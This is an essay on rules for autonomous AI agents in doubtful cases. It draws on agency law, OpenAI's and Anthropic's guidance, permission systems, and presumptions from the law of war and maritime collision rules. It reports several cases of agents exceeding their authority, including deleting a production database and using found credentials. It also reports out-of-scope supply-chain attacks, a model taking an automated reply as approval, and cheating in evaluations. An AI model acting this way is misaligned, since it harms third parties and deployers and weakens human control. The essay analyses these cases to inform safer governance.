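# Rules for autonomous AI agents in doubtful cases: legal limits, escalation to humans and accountability

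## What doubt means for an agent that acts on its own

An autonomous agent is a software or robotic system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a human approving each step. Self-driving cars and armed drones fit this definition, as does a newer kind of agent, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) with tools that let it browse the web, run code, send email or spend money. The law has no agreed definition yet, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes, and those in use vary in breadth. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes tying every agent to a responsible legal person, includes software, vehicles, robots and weapons. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) covers only agents that run on language models, but it identifies the feature that causes most of the trouble, which is that the model decides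 which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is running. The same agent can take different steps each time it runs the same task, so nobody can review and approve them beforehand.

Such agents work in open environments, like the internet, a road or a battlefield, where nobody can list every possible situation in advance. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) describes their surroundings as dynamic and only partly observable, meaning they change while the agent works and much of what matters is hidden from it.

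An agent has a developer, who builds the model or the agent; a deployer, who puts it to work and gives it access to accounts, files and machines; and a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. One person can be both deployer and principal, as the Australian Andrew Bird was when he set up OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into an agent, to book him into gym classes that filled quickly (The Indian Express, *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class*, 2026). The model was Claude, and its developer was Anthropic.

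An agent's scope of authority is what the principal has permitted, expressly or by reasonable implication. The implied part can be large. In the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, courts infer authority from the agent's position, from custom and from whatever reasonably goes with an express instruction, as Blycha and colleagues explain. Someone told to sell a car, for example, can presumably let a buyer test-drive it.

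An agent's access can be wider than its scope, meaning what it has been permitted to do. PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use, had stored a token (a string of characters that works like a password) for adding and removing web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the same token could also delete the data that the company kept with its hosting provider. In April 2026 a coding agent hit a login problem during a routine task. It found the token in an unrelated file and deleted the production database in nine seconds without asking anyone, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Nobody at PocketOS had permitted the deletion.

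Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authorisation. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran them in a simulated environment where the unauthorised step was technically possible. Agents took that step in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. All the tasks derive from cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in everyday use. The similar rates on matched tasks where the step did direct harm (17.9%) and where it did not (20.8%) are more telling. If a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and it deletes a few promotions itself, it has exceeded its scope even if nobody misses them.

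### Doubt of fact, of law and of mandate

An agent is in doubt when the information it has does not settle whether it is allowed to take an action. Doubt in this sense is a feature of the situation, so an agent can be in doubt without hesitating. In several of the worst cases, the agent acted without hesitating.

Doubt of fact is uncertainty about what the situation is. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes security exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from another machine in a fictional scenario. According to its prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and attacked them.

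Doubt of law is uncertainty about what the law allows. Bird's agent discovered that the gym's software accepted bookings weeks before the booking window opened. It was clear how the software behaved, but further probing would not have settled whether using such a flaw amounts to unlawful access.

The same story has an example of doubt of mandate, which is uncertainty about what the principal has authorised. Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent removed the member in first place, and when Bird ordered it to reverse this, it could not. His question might have been a request to act, or it might only have been a question. (Most people would have guessed the second, at least where a stranger's place was at stake.)

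Doubts about fact, law and mandate need separating because they are resolved in different ways. A closer look may settle a question of fact. A point of law needs a legal source or a lawyer, and sometimes a court. Only the principal can settle the mandate. Blycha and colleagues point out that a model trained on a great deal of law may still have no information about whose authority it carries.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for testing when agents check with their users, distinguishes fact from mandate in the answers a model can give. An agent that asks which of two identically named files the user means needs a fact, while one that asks whether it may permanently delete a file needs permission, which can be necessary "even when every fact is known". Three computer-science students labelled every scenario. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect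 agreement, their agreement was .543 on whether the agent should simply act, and .437 when they also had to choose between asking permission, asking for a fact and refusing. The panel was small, but it seems easier to see that something needs checking than to identify what needs checking.

### Why written rules leave such cases

A longer rulebook would remove only some of this doubt, because of a distinction legal theorists draw between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether AI models' legal judgments match people's, gives the example of a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. A standard, such as "reasonable care", requires a judgment based on the circumstances, such as how soon a grocery store has to clean up a spill.

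Clear rules miss some cases. A driver doing 45 on black ice can be within the speed limit and still be driving dangerously. A standard against driving too fast for the weather covers that driver, but people can disagree about how fast is too fast. Drafters can't avoid this by writing the standard out in full because, as *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) observes, nobody could list in advance every reasonable action in every possible situation. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a 1992 passage in which the legal scholar Louis Kaplow says that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. It therefore makes sense to write rules for common situations, which leaves rare ones without a rule.

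Instructions to agents have the same gaps, usually wider ones. Users rarely list what is off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes, so the agent has to infer its scope from context. *Law Informs Code* (2022) compares this to contracts, which also leave some events unaddressed. Company security policies have gaps too. In TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Vakaris Noreika of the security vendor NordLayer says that controls "only ever cover the cases someone foresaw". He is surely right about this, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

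Gaps in the rules are also a bigger problem with agents than with people. An agent with a broad goal tries one route after another, and the routes that remain open are often ones no rule-maker thought to close. Scientific American, reporting on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, says that agents with real-world access can find and exploit ambiguities in the rules without any agenda of their own. An agent may therefore run into gaps more often than their number would suggest.

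One response is to have agents learn standards instead of trying to write complete rules. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* argues that models can learn from past legal decisions what a standard requires and apply it from the start, without waiting for a court to work out its meaning. The results in *DelegationBench* give some reason for caution. When Pochampally stated the rules explicitly, the three models he tested followed them with 97.3% to 100% accuracy (averaged so that common and rare answers count equally). When the scenarios left the matter to judgment, ten models matched the students' majority label on only 50.6% to 73.4% of them. Part of that shortfall must come from the questions themselves, given how often the students disagreed with one another. But when informed people do not share an agent's judgment, the agent cannot act on it and expect its principal to endorse the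 result. Standards cover more cases than explicit rules but work less well, so an agent also needs a procedure for the cases that neither settles.

### A password to someone else's server

Suppose a small online shop's product pages go blank overnight. The manager gives an AI agent access to the shop's web server and tells it to get the pages working again. The agent traces the fault to a server belonging to the shop's supplier, where someone has switched off the feed of prices and photographs. It finds a user name and password for that server in an old configuration file on the shop's machine, along with a log entry from that morning showing that the password still works. Logging in and switching the feed back on would finish the job, but nobody has mentioned the password to the agent, and its instructions contain nothing about the supplier.

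Part of the agent's doubt is about facts. The supplier may have issued the password to the shop for this purpose, or one of the supplier's technicians may have left it there by accident. The password may open only the feed settings, or it may open everything, as the PocketOS token did. The supplier may have switched the feed off by mistake or on purpose, perhaps over an unpaid bill.

It is also not obvious whether the law treats logging in as unauthorised access when the password is genuine but nobody provided it for this use. Related questions are now before a court. In a November 2026 complaint described by Blycha and colleagues, the State of California alleges, among other things, that OpenAI caused or allowed its agents to gain unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, in part through stolen credentials. This is only one side's claim, and the shop's password may not be stolen.

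The mandate, "Get the pages working", is also unclear. It could cover whatever the repair takes, or only changes to the shop's own server.

These doubts arise together, and the answer to one changes the others. If the supplier gave the shop the password to control the feed, the legal question is mostly settled, and the remaining doubt is whether the manager wanted the agent to use it. If a technician left the password behind, even the manager's clear approval counts for little, because the shop cannot authorize access to someone else's machine.

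The example is invented, but similar cases have happened. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) describes a staff member asking the model to submit a change to shared code on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token and used it. By Anthropic's account, the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else, so it lacked permission, and better facts would not have helped. SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies* reports that in a May 2026 security test, Google's Gemini got into two of the three companies with working credentials it had found in a public code repository.

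### From limit to accountability

An action like the login should pass through six steps. The first is a limit set before the agent starts. If the shop had confined the agent to the shop's own machines, there would be nothing left to decide. Where no limit covers the action, a default applies. This is usually a doubt rule, which fixes what to assume or do when nobody can settle a question in time, for example to treat any password that turns up unannounced as someone else's. The third step is the escalation trigger, the condition that makes the agent stop and hand the case to a human with the authority to decide it. How likely and how serious a mistake must be to justify stopping can partly be calculated. The fourth step is the human decision, for which the manager needs to know whose server it is as well as that the agent is asking to continue. If it is two in the morning and no answer comes,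 the agent needs a fallback state, which is what it does in the meantime, such as leaving the pages blank with a notice. The last step is accountability. If the login damages the supplier's system, someone has to answer for it, and the usual legal method is attribution, which means treating the agent's act as the act of a particular person or organisation.

When an early step is weak, more depends on the later ones. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, list overbroad authority, ambiguous instructions and weak escalation rules among the sources of harm. Somebody could have corrected each of these faults before the agent acted. Afterwards, they write, it becomes unclear who exercised judgment, who had authority and who is accountable.

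The limits, defaults, human help and accountability that apply to an agent in a doubtful case depend on who is behind it. A soldier has rules of engagement, the orders that govern when to use force and who must approve it, and the law of war supplies some defaults for doubt. The soldier can normally ask a superior, standing orders cover at least some cases where no answer comes, and both the soldier and the commander may have to answer for a crime. A company's agent is limited by its instructions and access permissions, and its defaults are whatever its developer and deployer built in. Its principal can decide a doubtful case but may be asleep or may not know the answer. If the agent harms a supplier, the supplier at least has a company to sue. An ownerless agent, whose principal is unknown, absent or unable to direct it, has only the limits and defaults already in its software or its surroundings.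 It may stop and escalate, but nobody with authority receives the question, so the outcome depends on its fallback. Any harm may fall into an accountability gap, with no person whom a court could fairly or practically hold to answer.

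## Limits set before the agent acts

Before the agent found the password, the shop's manager could have settled what it was allowed to do on the supplier's server. An instruction to change nothing outside the shop's own machines would have been enough, as would a firewall that blocked logins to other companies' servers. Even without either, anti-hacking laws penalize people who misuse passwords. A limit on an agent can therefore be a legal duty on the people behind it, an instruction the model is given in training or in its prompt, or a technical barrier outside the model. These limits fail in different ways, so it matters which one a deployer relies on.

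### Duties, instructions and barriers

Courts and regulators enforce legal duties, and they enforce them against people. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes two recent Californian statutes of this kind. AB 316 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading, as a defence on its own, that the system acted autonomously. SB 53 obliges developers of the most capable models to maintain safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Such duties affect what an agent does only if a developer or deployer, with liability in mind, turns them into instructions or barriers beforehand. If nobody does, the law arrives after the harm, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. (Some researchers want agents that refuse illegal acts themselves, an idea known as law-following AI.)

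An instruction works only as far as the model follows it, because nothing else enforces it. Training can also fail to carry over from one kind of work to another, as Anthropic concluded about its Claude 4 models. Most of the data it had used to teach them good behaviour came from ordinary chats without tool use. That had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but not in tests where the model acted as an agent. Anthropic now thinks that gaps in this training largely explain the misbehaviour it saw in those tests.

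Software outside the model enforces technical barriers, so they do not depend on the model following instructions. Permissions determine which files, accounts and commands an agent can use, a sandbox confines it to a sealed-off part of a machine, and a spending cap blocks payments above a set amount. These barriers fail when somebody configures them wrongly, as in the security exercises that Sophos described.

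Barriers can also work as configured and still allow actions the user did not authorise. In *AgenticOS*, a design for an operating system built around agents, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this to a mismatch between the task a user authorises and the powers the operating system grants. A user might ask an agent to organise and summarise a project's experimental results, but the operating system grants general powers, such as reading files and opening network connections, which the agent can combine to do something far outside that task. An agent with permission to read an internal data source, summarise it and write a report could leak confidential information without taking a forbidden step. The researchers therefore think a sandbox is not enough on its own.

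### Authority as a reasonable agent would read it

Agency law has long addressed how human agents should read incomplete instructions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, sets out the test in section 2.02. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives. Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty.

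An agent who guesses wrong can therefore still have had authority if the guess was reasonable, but one who knows that the principal meant something narrower than the words cannot rely on the literal wording. Section 2.02 has no separate rule about when to ask for clarification, but the reasonableness test largely determines when an agent should. An agent who sees two plausible readings of an instruction, with very different consequences, and could settle the matter with a phone call will struggle to defend acting on one of them without asking. The same guess is easier to defend if the principal is out of reach and delay would cause serious loss.

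Yao's first case shows how the test applies. The *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao comments that the language of authorisation can point both ways here, since a user may permit broad outreach while having only meetings in mind. Section 2.02 seems to give a firmer answer than that. A person sent to arrange meetings, with no budget for sponsorship, would realise that spending $31,000 was a separate decision, and Heyneman would be awake in a few hours. (A spending cap might not have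 helped, because the agent promised money instead of paying it.)

In a second, harder case, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit fixes, blog and respond to activity on GitHub, with very little instruction and no review before publication. The agent was plainly authorized to blog, but whether it was authorized to publish this post depends on what a reasonable person would infer about the operator's wishes. Such broad permission and brief instructions provide little basis for that inference. Still, it is hard to believe that many operators would want their agent to publish a personal attack.

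Formally, none of this law applies to the software. Under the *Restatement*, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf, and the official commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Most of section 2.02 can still serve as a standard for designing and judging AI agents, because its main test is objective. One can ask how a reasonable person with the same instructions and files would have understood them, without deciding whether a model believes anything. Yao similarly wants courts to use the interaction log to find the point where the agent left the authorised undertaking, and to avoid arguments about the user's private intentions or the inner workings of a neural network.

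The idea of the agent's "position" applies less well to an AI agent. An employee of five years knows which suppliers are easily offended and what angered the manager last month. An AI agent may have only its prompt and whatever it finds while working, like a capable person on the first morning of a job. It should therefore read instructions more narrowly than an experienced employee would, as a reasonable newcomer does. The duty of loyalty is also weaker for an AI agent, because an employee who ignores the employer's interests may lose the job or pay damages, while a model has nothing comparable at stake.

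In the shop, "Get the pages working" implies authority to read the logs and restart the web server, which are incidental to any repair. The repair also literally requires logging in to the supplier's server, because the fault is there. But the agent has notice that the server belongs to another company and that nobody gave it the password for this purpose. A new employee would tell the manager what they had found and ask before logging in. The login is therefore probably outside the agent's actual authority, whether or not the supplier would object.

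### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers have tried to write this kind of judgment down. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, including when they act as agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rules on scope and side effects to September 12, 2025. OpenAI's summaries of later revisions, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026, mention no change to these rules, but they do mention minor edits without listing them. Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) on January 21. At the time, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, described it as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. The difference between the two documents is similar to that between rules and standards, although each contains some of both.

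OpenAI's rules on scope are stricter than agency law. Before acting on its own, the model must share an understanding with the user of which sub-goals it can pursue, how much money, time or access it can use, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model first restates its limits, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It must then stay within the scope even if a step outside would seem to be in the user's best interest: "No exceptions apply". If it cannot finish within the scope, it must tell the user and seek approval. It may not hack, deceive or acquire resources unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises this, and any other agent it delegates work to must observe the same scope. A human agent who reasonably infers permission has actual authority under agency law, whereas OpenAI's rules allow inference to help establish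 the scope at the start but not to widen it later.

Anthropic treats scope as part of professional conduct. It wants Claude to behave as a highly ethical and competent professional would, which includes staying within what its principals have asked for and authorised, and taking care with any access they have entrusted to it. Both companies' rules count against using the supplier's password. Under OpenAI's rules, the login is outside any scope the manager has agreed to and may also be hacking. Under Anthropic's, Claude has to recognise that nobody entrusted it with a password it merely found. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to act on this distinction between found and entrusted access when it used the misplaced GitHub token.

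To limit side effects, OpenAI says a model should prefer steps that it can easily undo. Before an irreversible step, it should consider backing up the data, doing a trial run and recording how to reverse the damage. If asked to delete six months of old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. It must also assume that its actions have real effects, even when it is probably in a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. The agent in the Sophos exercises assumed that its actions on real systems would have no real effects.

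Anthropic focuses more on when to stop. Waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, and should keep its choices reversible in the meantime. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. This approach gives a model fewer specific items to check than OpenAI's list, but its reasoning is easier to apply to actions that no list mentions.

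The two differ most in how they handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Its own fixed rules, called root rules, come first, followed by its system-level instructions, the developer's, the user's and finally a set of default guidelines. ("Developer" here means a customer who builds on the model, often the deployer.) At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one, but if two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users, but it describes how to weigh their requests instead of ranking them completely. One of its more definite rules is that if an operator gives conflicting instructions and one is more permissive than the other, Claude should follow the more cautious one.

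A ranking does little to resolve a single unclear instruction, like the manager's. In that case OpenAI wants an agent to "err on the side of caution" and minimise any irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause. It also gives text that the model finds through its tools no authority by default. Suppose the old configuration file in the shop contained a comment with an instruction to use this login to restart the feed. By default, the comment would not authorise the agent to do so. But OpenAI says the October 2025 revision allows a model in some cases to treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. An agent could use this exception to justify using the login. The better reading is surely that the condition rules this out, because changing settings on another company's server is such a side effect.

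Both documents describe the developers' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, so testing is needed to determine how often agents stay within scope.

### Whether agents stay in scope

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed tests, including one on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. All runs took place in simulation, with the classifiers that normally block this activity switched off.

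Unclear wording does not explain all of these attacks. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI had explicitly limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Section 2.02 would not support that reading. Authority comes from what the principal communicates, so an agent that doubts whether a principal wrote the message has little ground for relying on it. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked and attacked less often, so a tendency to ask is poor evidence that an agent will stay in scope.

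By contrast, OpenAI reports in the system card for Astra that, in its own tests, the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The card also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls in browsing and workplace settings.

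These results need not contradict AISI's, since a model can overstep less often in ordinary work and more often in security work. Most coding tasks probably offer few occasions for a supply-chain attack, while AISI's scenarios gave the model both the opportunity and a goal that an attack would serve. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, which AISI names as the main limitation of its findings and OpenAI acknowledges as a problem with its own. Deployers can learn little from a good average about how a model will handle unusual tasks, where instructions are also most likely to have gaps.

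An earlier AISI evaluation shows such a gap. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 events that investigators identified, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI had also switched on live internet access so that the agents could download tools, but it meant them to attack only the simulated networks. Most of the internet was on neither list. A sensible person would have assumed the connection was for downloading tools, so the agents' doubt of mandate was slight, but a sentence stating that purpose would have removed it.

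Agents also break rules during tests. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which require models to hack within a defined scope and a set of rules. The results suggest that written rules alone are a weak limit on an agent that is good at getting past them. They do not show how often an office agent would cheat, because the evaluations reward ingenuity in getting past obstacles.

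### Allow, ask or deny

Many coding agents therefore combine instructions with a permission system outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three types of rules. An allow rule lets an action proceed without a prompt, an ask rule makes the software wait for the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. Each rule names a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands, and can be limited to particular files or commands. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a deny rule overrides an allow rule for the same action. If no rule applies, the default mode generally lets the agent read files in its working folder but requires the user's approval before the agent edits a file or runs a command that could change something. Users can choose modes with fewer prompts, including one that skips them altogether.

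Suppose the shop's manager has set a few such rules and left everything else at the default.

| What the agent tries to do | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the web server's logs | Allow | It reads them |
| Open the old configuration file | Allow, as for any file in the shop's folder | It reads the file and now has the password |
| Restart the web server | Ask | It waits for the manager |
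| Delete the product database | Deny | The software blocks it |
| Log in to the supplier's server | None | By default, it waits for the manager |

The system works well here because it asks by default before running an unforeseen command, so it stops the agent at the login even though nobody had thought about the supplier. A similar prompt before the deletion would have saved PocketOS's database, assuming that whoever saw it understood what the command would do. The weak point is the second row. Reading a file looks harmless, and the manager had no reason to forbid it without knowing that the file held a password.

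The protection in the last row is also fragile. A manager who is tired of prompts might allow all network commands and would then not see the login. A deny rule for the usual remote-login command would be safer, but it matches the text of a command, so a short script that opened the same connection under another name could avoid it. A sandbox that restricts network addresses doesn't depend on the command's text, but the supplier's address may well be on the permitted list because the shop's pages take their prices and photographs from the supplier. Fetching a price and logging in to change the settings can look the same to a sandbox that checks only addresses.

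Zhao and colleagues propose a finer barrier. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest, a structured declaration of what the task needs, such as which files it will read, which web addresses it will contact and what kinds of request it will send there. The operating system builds only the functions that the manifest covers, so the agent has no function to call for anything else. Rules for moving data can allow a transfer, deny it or require human approval, and the manifest also marks risky steps that a person must confirm, such as sending an email or transferring money. A separate gateway holds the passwords, so the agent can use a service without having a password it could copy. In the shop, the manifest could let the agent fetch product data from the supplier and do nothing else there. The agent might still read the forgotten password, but it could not use it.

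This architecture is a proposal, and its security depends on manifests and human approvals coming from a trusted source. Help Net Security also reports AISI's warning that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Even if nothing could escape a barrier, whoever set it would need to know what the task required. When the manager asked for the repair, nobody knew that the fault was on the supplier's server. A manifest written then would either have blocked the repair by leaving out changes to that server, even if the supplier was willing to permit them, or been loose enough to let the agent log in with a password the shop might not have had the right to use.

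## When the facts are unclear: rules that say what to assume

The shop's agent may be unable to find out where the password came from before the manager needs the pages back. A doubt rule lets it act without knowing. The rule has three parts: a question, the amount of doubt that activates the rule, and the assumption to make. For example, the manager could tell the agent to treat a password as someone else's unless the shop's files show who issued it and for what purpose.

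The agent has to act on the assumption even if it doesn't believe it. It might have good grounds to estimate that the supplier probably did issue the password, and the rule would still keep it from logging in. If the assumption is false, the pages stay blank unnecessarily.

Soldiers choosing targets and crews of ships on converging courses both have rules that say what to assume when the facts are unclear. Doubt is a reason for soldiers not to attack, but it can require a ship's crew to change course.

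### Civilians, houses and schools

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, allows attacks on fighters and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains one rule for doubt about persons and another for doubt about objects. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using one of them to contribute effectively to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

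Both rules are narrower than they look. Article 52(3) applies only to objects that normally have a civilian use. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) notes that the Protocol has no equivalent presumption for objects in general, although an attack based on an unreasonable conclusion about any object is still unlawful.

Article 50(1) concerns a person's status, but civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A soldier can therefore be sure that a man is a civilian and still not know whether the law protects him at that moment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He stays protected if he steals them for personal gain, but is a lawful target during the theft if he is doing it to help the enemy, and the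 two thefts may look identical. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyber operations, could not agree whether the presumption covers doubt about conduct, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), by Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan.

Attackers must also try to resolve the doubt before they apply the assumption. Article 57 obliges them to do everything feasible to verify the target, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher discuss sending an unmanned aircraft ahead to narrow down where the enemy is. An attacker who could do this at little risk would have to do so, but not if the aircraft would face a danger out of proportion to what it might reveal, or if another operation needed it more.

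The presumption also matters for people who are not the target of an attack. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that a bystander of doubtful status counts as a civilian in that calculation.

### How much doubt is enough

Neither article states how much doubt triggers it. If any doubt were enough, soldiers could hardly ever fire, because they are almost never certain. The Lieber Institute article finds general agreement that an attacker does not need "absolute conviction", but very little agreement beyond that.

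When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available at the time, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan found other readings in official documents. Under one state's military manual, people are protected until its forces are sure they are not civilians, although the same passage cites a judgment that uses a test of reasonableness. Another state says that if doubt remains after all feasible precautions, commanders should weigh it against the consequences of not attacking.

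According to Schmitt and Thurnher, doubt bars an attack if it is enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances, taking into account the value of the target, the danger to the attacker's own side and the chance of a later opportunity. On this view, the threshold depends on the situation, so the same blurred figure on a screen might be a lawful target near a unit under fire but not on a quiet road.

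The United States never ratified the Protocol. The 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual* stated that under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". An article in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) series quotes the passage. The Pentagon's lawyers had worried that fighters without uniforms would exploit a presumption, and that it would give defenders less reason to keep their forces away from civilians.

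On July 31, 2023, the Department of Defense reversed this position. The revised text, quoted in another article in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, says that commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is the "starting point" for a good-faith judgment. Supporters welcomed the change because they thought the old text misstated the law, but critics objected that the new text went further than customary law and could severely constrain the armed forces.

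The revision goes further than the Protocol in one respect, since it also covers objects with no normal civilian use. But like the Protocol, it doesn't specify how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply. A commander still has to decide how strong the information must be before it "indicates" a military objective, and a sincere judgment based on fairly weak evidence might satisfy the wording. The American and British positions may be closer in practice than in their wording.

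Some of the dispute concerns incentives. Schmitt has argued elsewhere that when attackers doubt whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, they should be free to presume that he is, because people who choose to behave suspiciously create the doubt themselves. This rule would encourage civilians to keep away from the fighting. Nils Melzer, defending the ICRC's view, replies that people often arouse suspicion just by being in a particular place, for example when they approach a checkpoint. Melzer's argument seems stronger, at least in cities, where many people have nowhere safer to go.

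### At sea, doubt can require action

Rule 7(a) of the international collision regulations of 1972 requires every vessel to use all available means to determine whether there is a risk of collision. It adds that "if there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist," which explicitly sets a very low threshold for doubt. Rule 7(c) also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information, so a crew cannot conclude from a faint echo that the way is clear.

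Once a risk is deemed to exist, the steering rules apply. If two power-driven ships in sight of each other are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. The other must hold its course and speed, at least at first, so that its movements stay predictable. A ship that must give way can therefore break the rules by sailing on while its crew waits for certainty. It may slow down or stop to give the crew time for a better look, but this is also a change of behaviour.

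Both rules are written to avoid the worse mistake. A needless turn usually costs a ship some fuel and a few minutes, while a collision can sink it. In war, the presumption protects people from an attack that nobody can undo. The difference is that soldiers who wrongly hold their fire may be killed by the person they spared. This probably explains why states accept "any doubt" at sea and resist it in war. (A turn isn't always safe either, since in a crowded strait it can put the ship in the path of a third.)

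The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is developing a code for autonomous ships. Its 2025 roadmap scheduled adoption of a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory version by July 2030, with the mandatory version taking effect in January 2032. The collision regulations already apply to these ships, but no binding international code yet specifies how their software should measure "any doubt".

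Software agents can also have rules for what to assume when in doubt. For example, OpenAI requires a model to assume that its actions have real effects. The table lists this rule with the others.

| Rule | Question | Doubt that activates it | Assumption | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Is this person a civilian? | Disputed | Yes | No attack, unless the person is taking a direct part in the fighting |
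| Article 52(3) | Is the enemy using this school or house? | Disputed | No | No attack |
| Rule 7(a) | Is there a risk of collision? | Any | Yes | The steering rules apply |
| OpenAI's rule on simulations | Are the effects real? | Any, unless someone has explicitly said they are not | Yes | The model takes the same care as with real systems |
| The shop's password rule | Did someone issue this password for this use? | The files do not show it | No | The agent does not log in |

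The last two rules are much easier for a machine to apply, because neither requires it to estimate a probability. The agent only has to check whether someone has made an explicit statement or whether a record exists. It can misread a record, but a developer can test for that. Anyone writing a doubt rule for an agent should first look for a condition that can be checked this way. A battlefield often provides no such record, so the machine would have to estimate the doubt itself.

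### Turning doubt into a number

Schmitt and Thurnher think a weapon's software could, in principle, hold fire whenever doubt about a target reached a set level. The software could give values to what its sensors detect and combine them into the likelihood that the target is lawful. A small body, which suggests a child, would sharply lower that likelihood, and a person firing a weapon would raise it. They call their examples overly simple and expect the real programming to be very hard.

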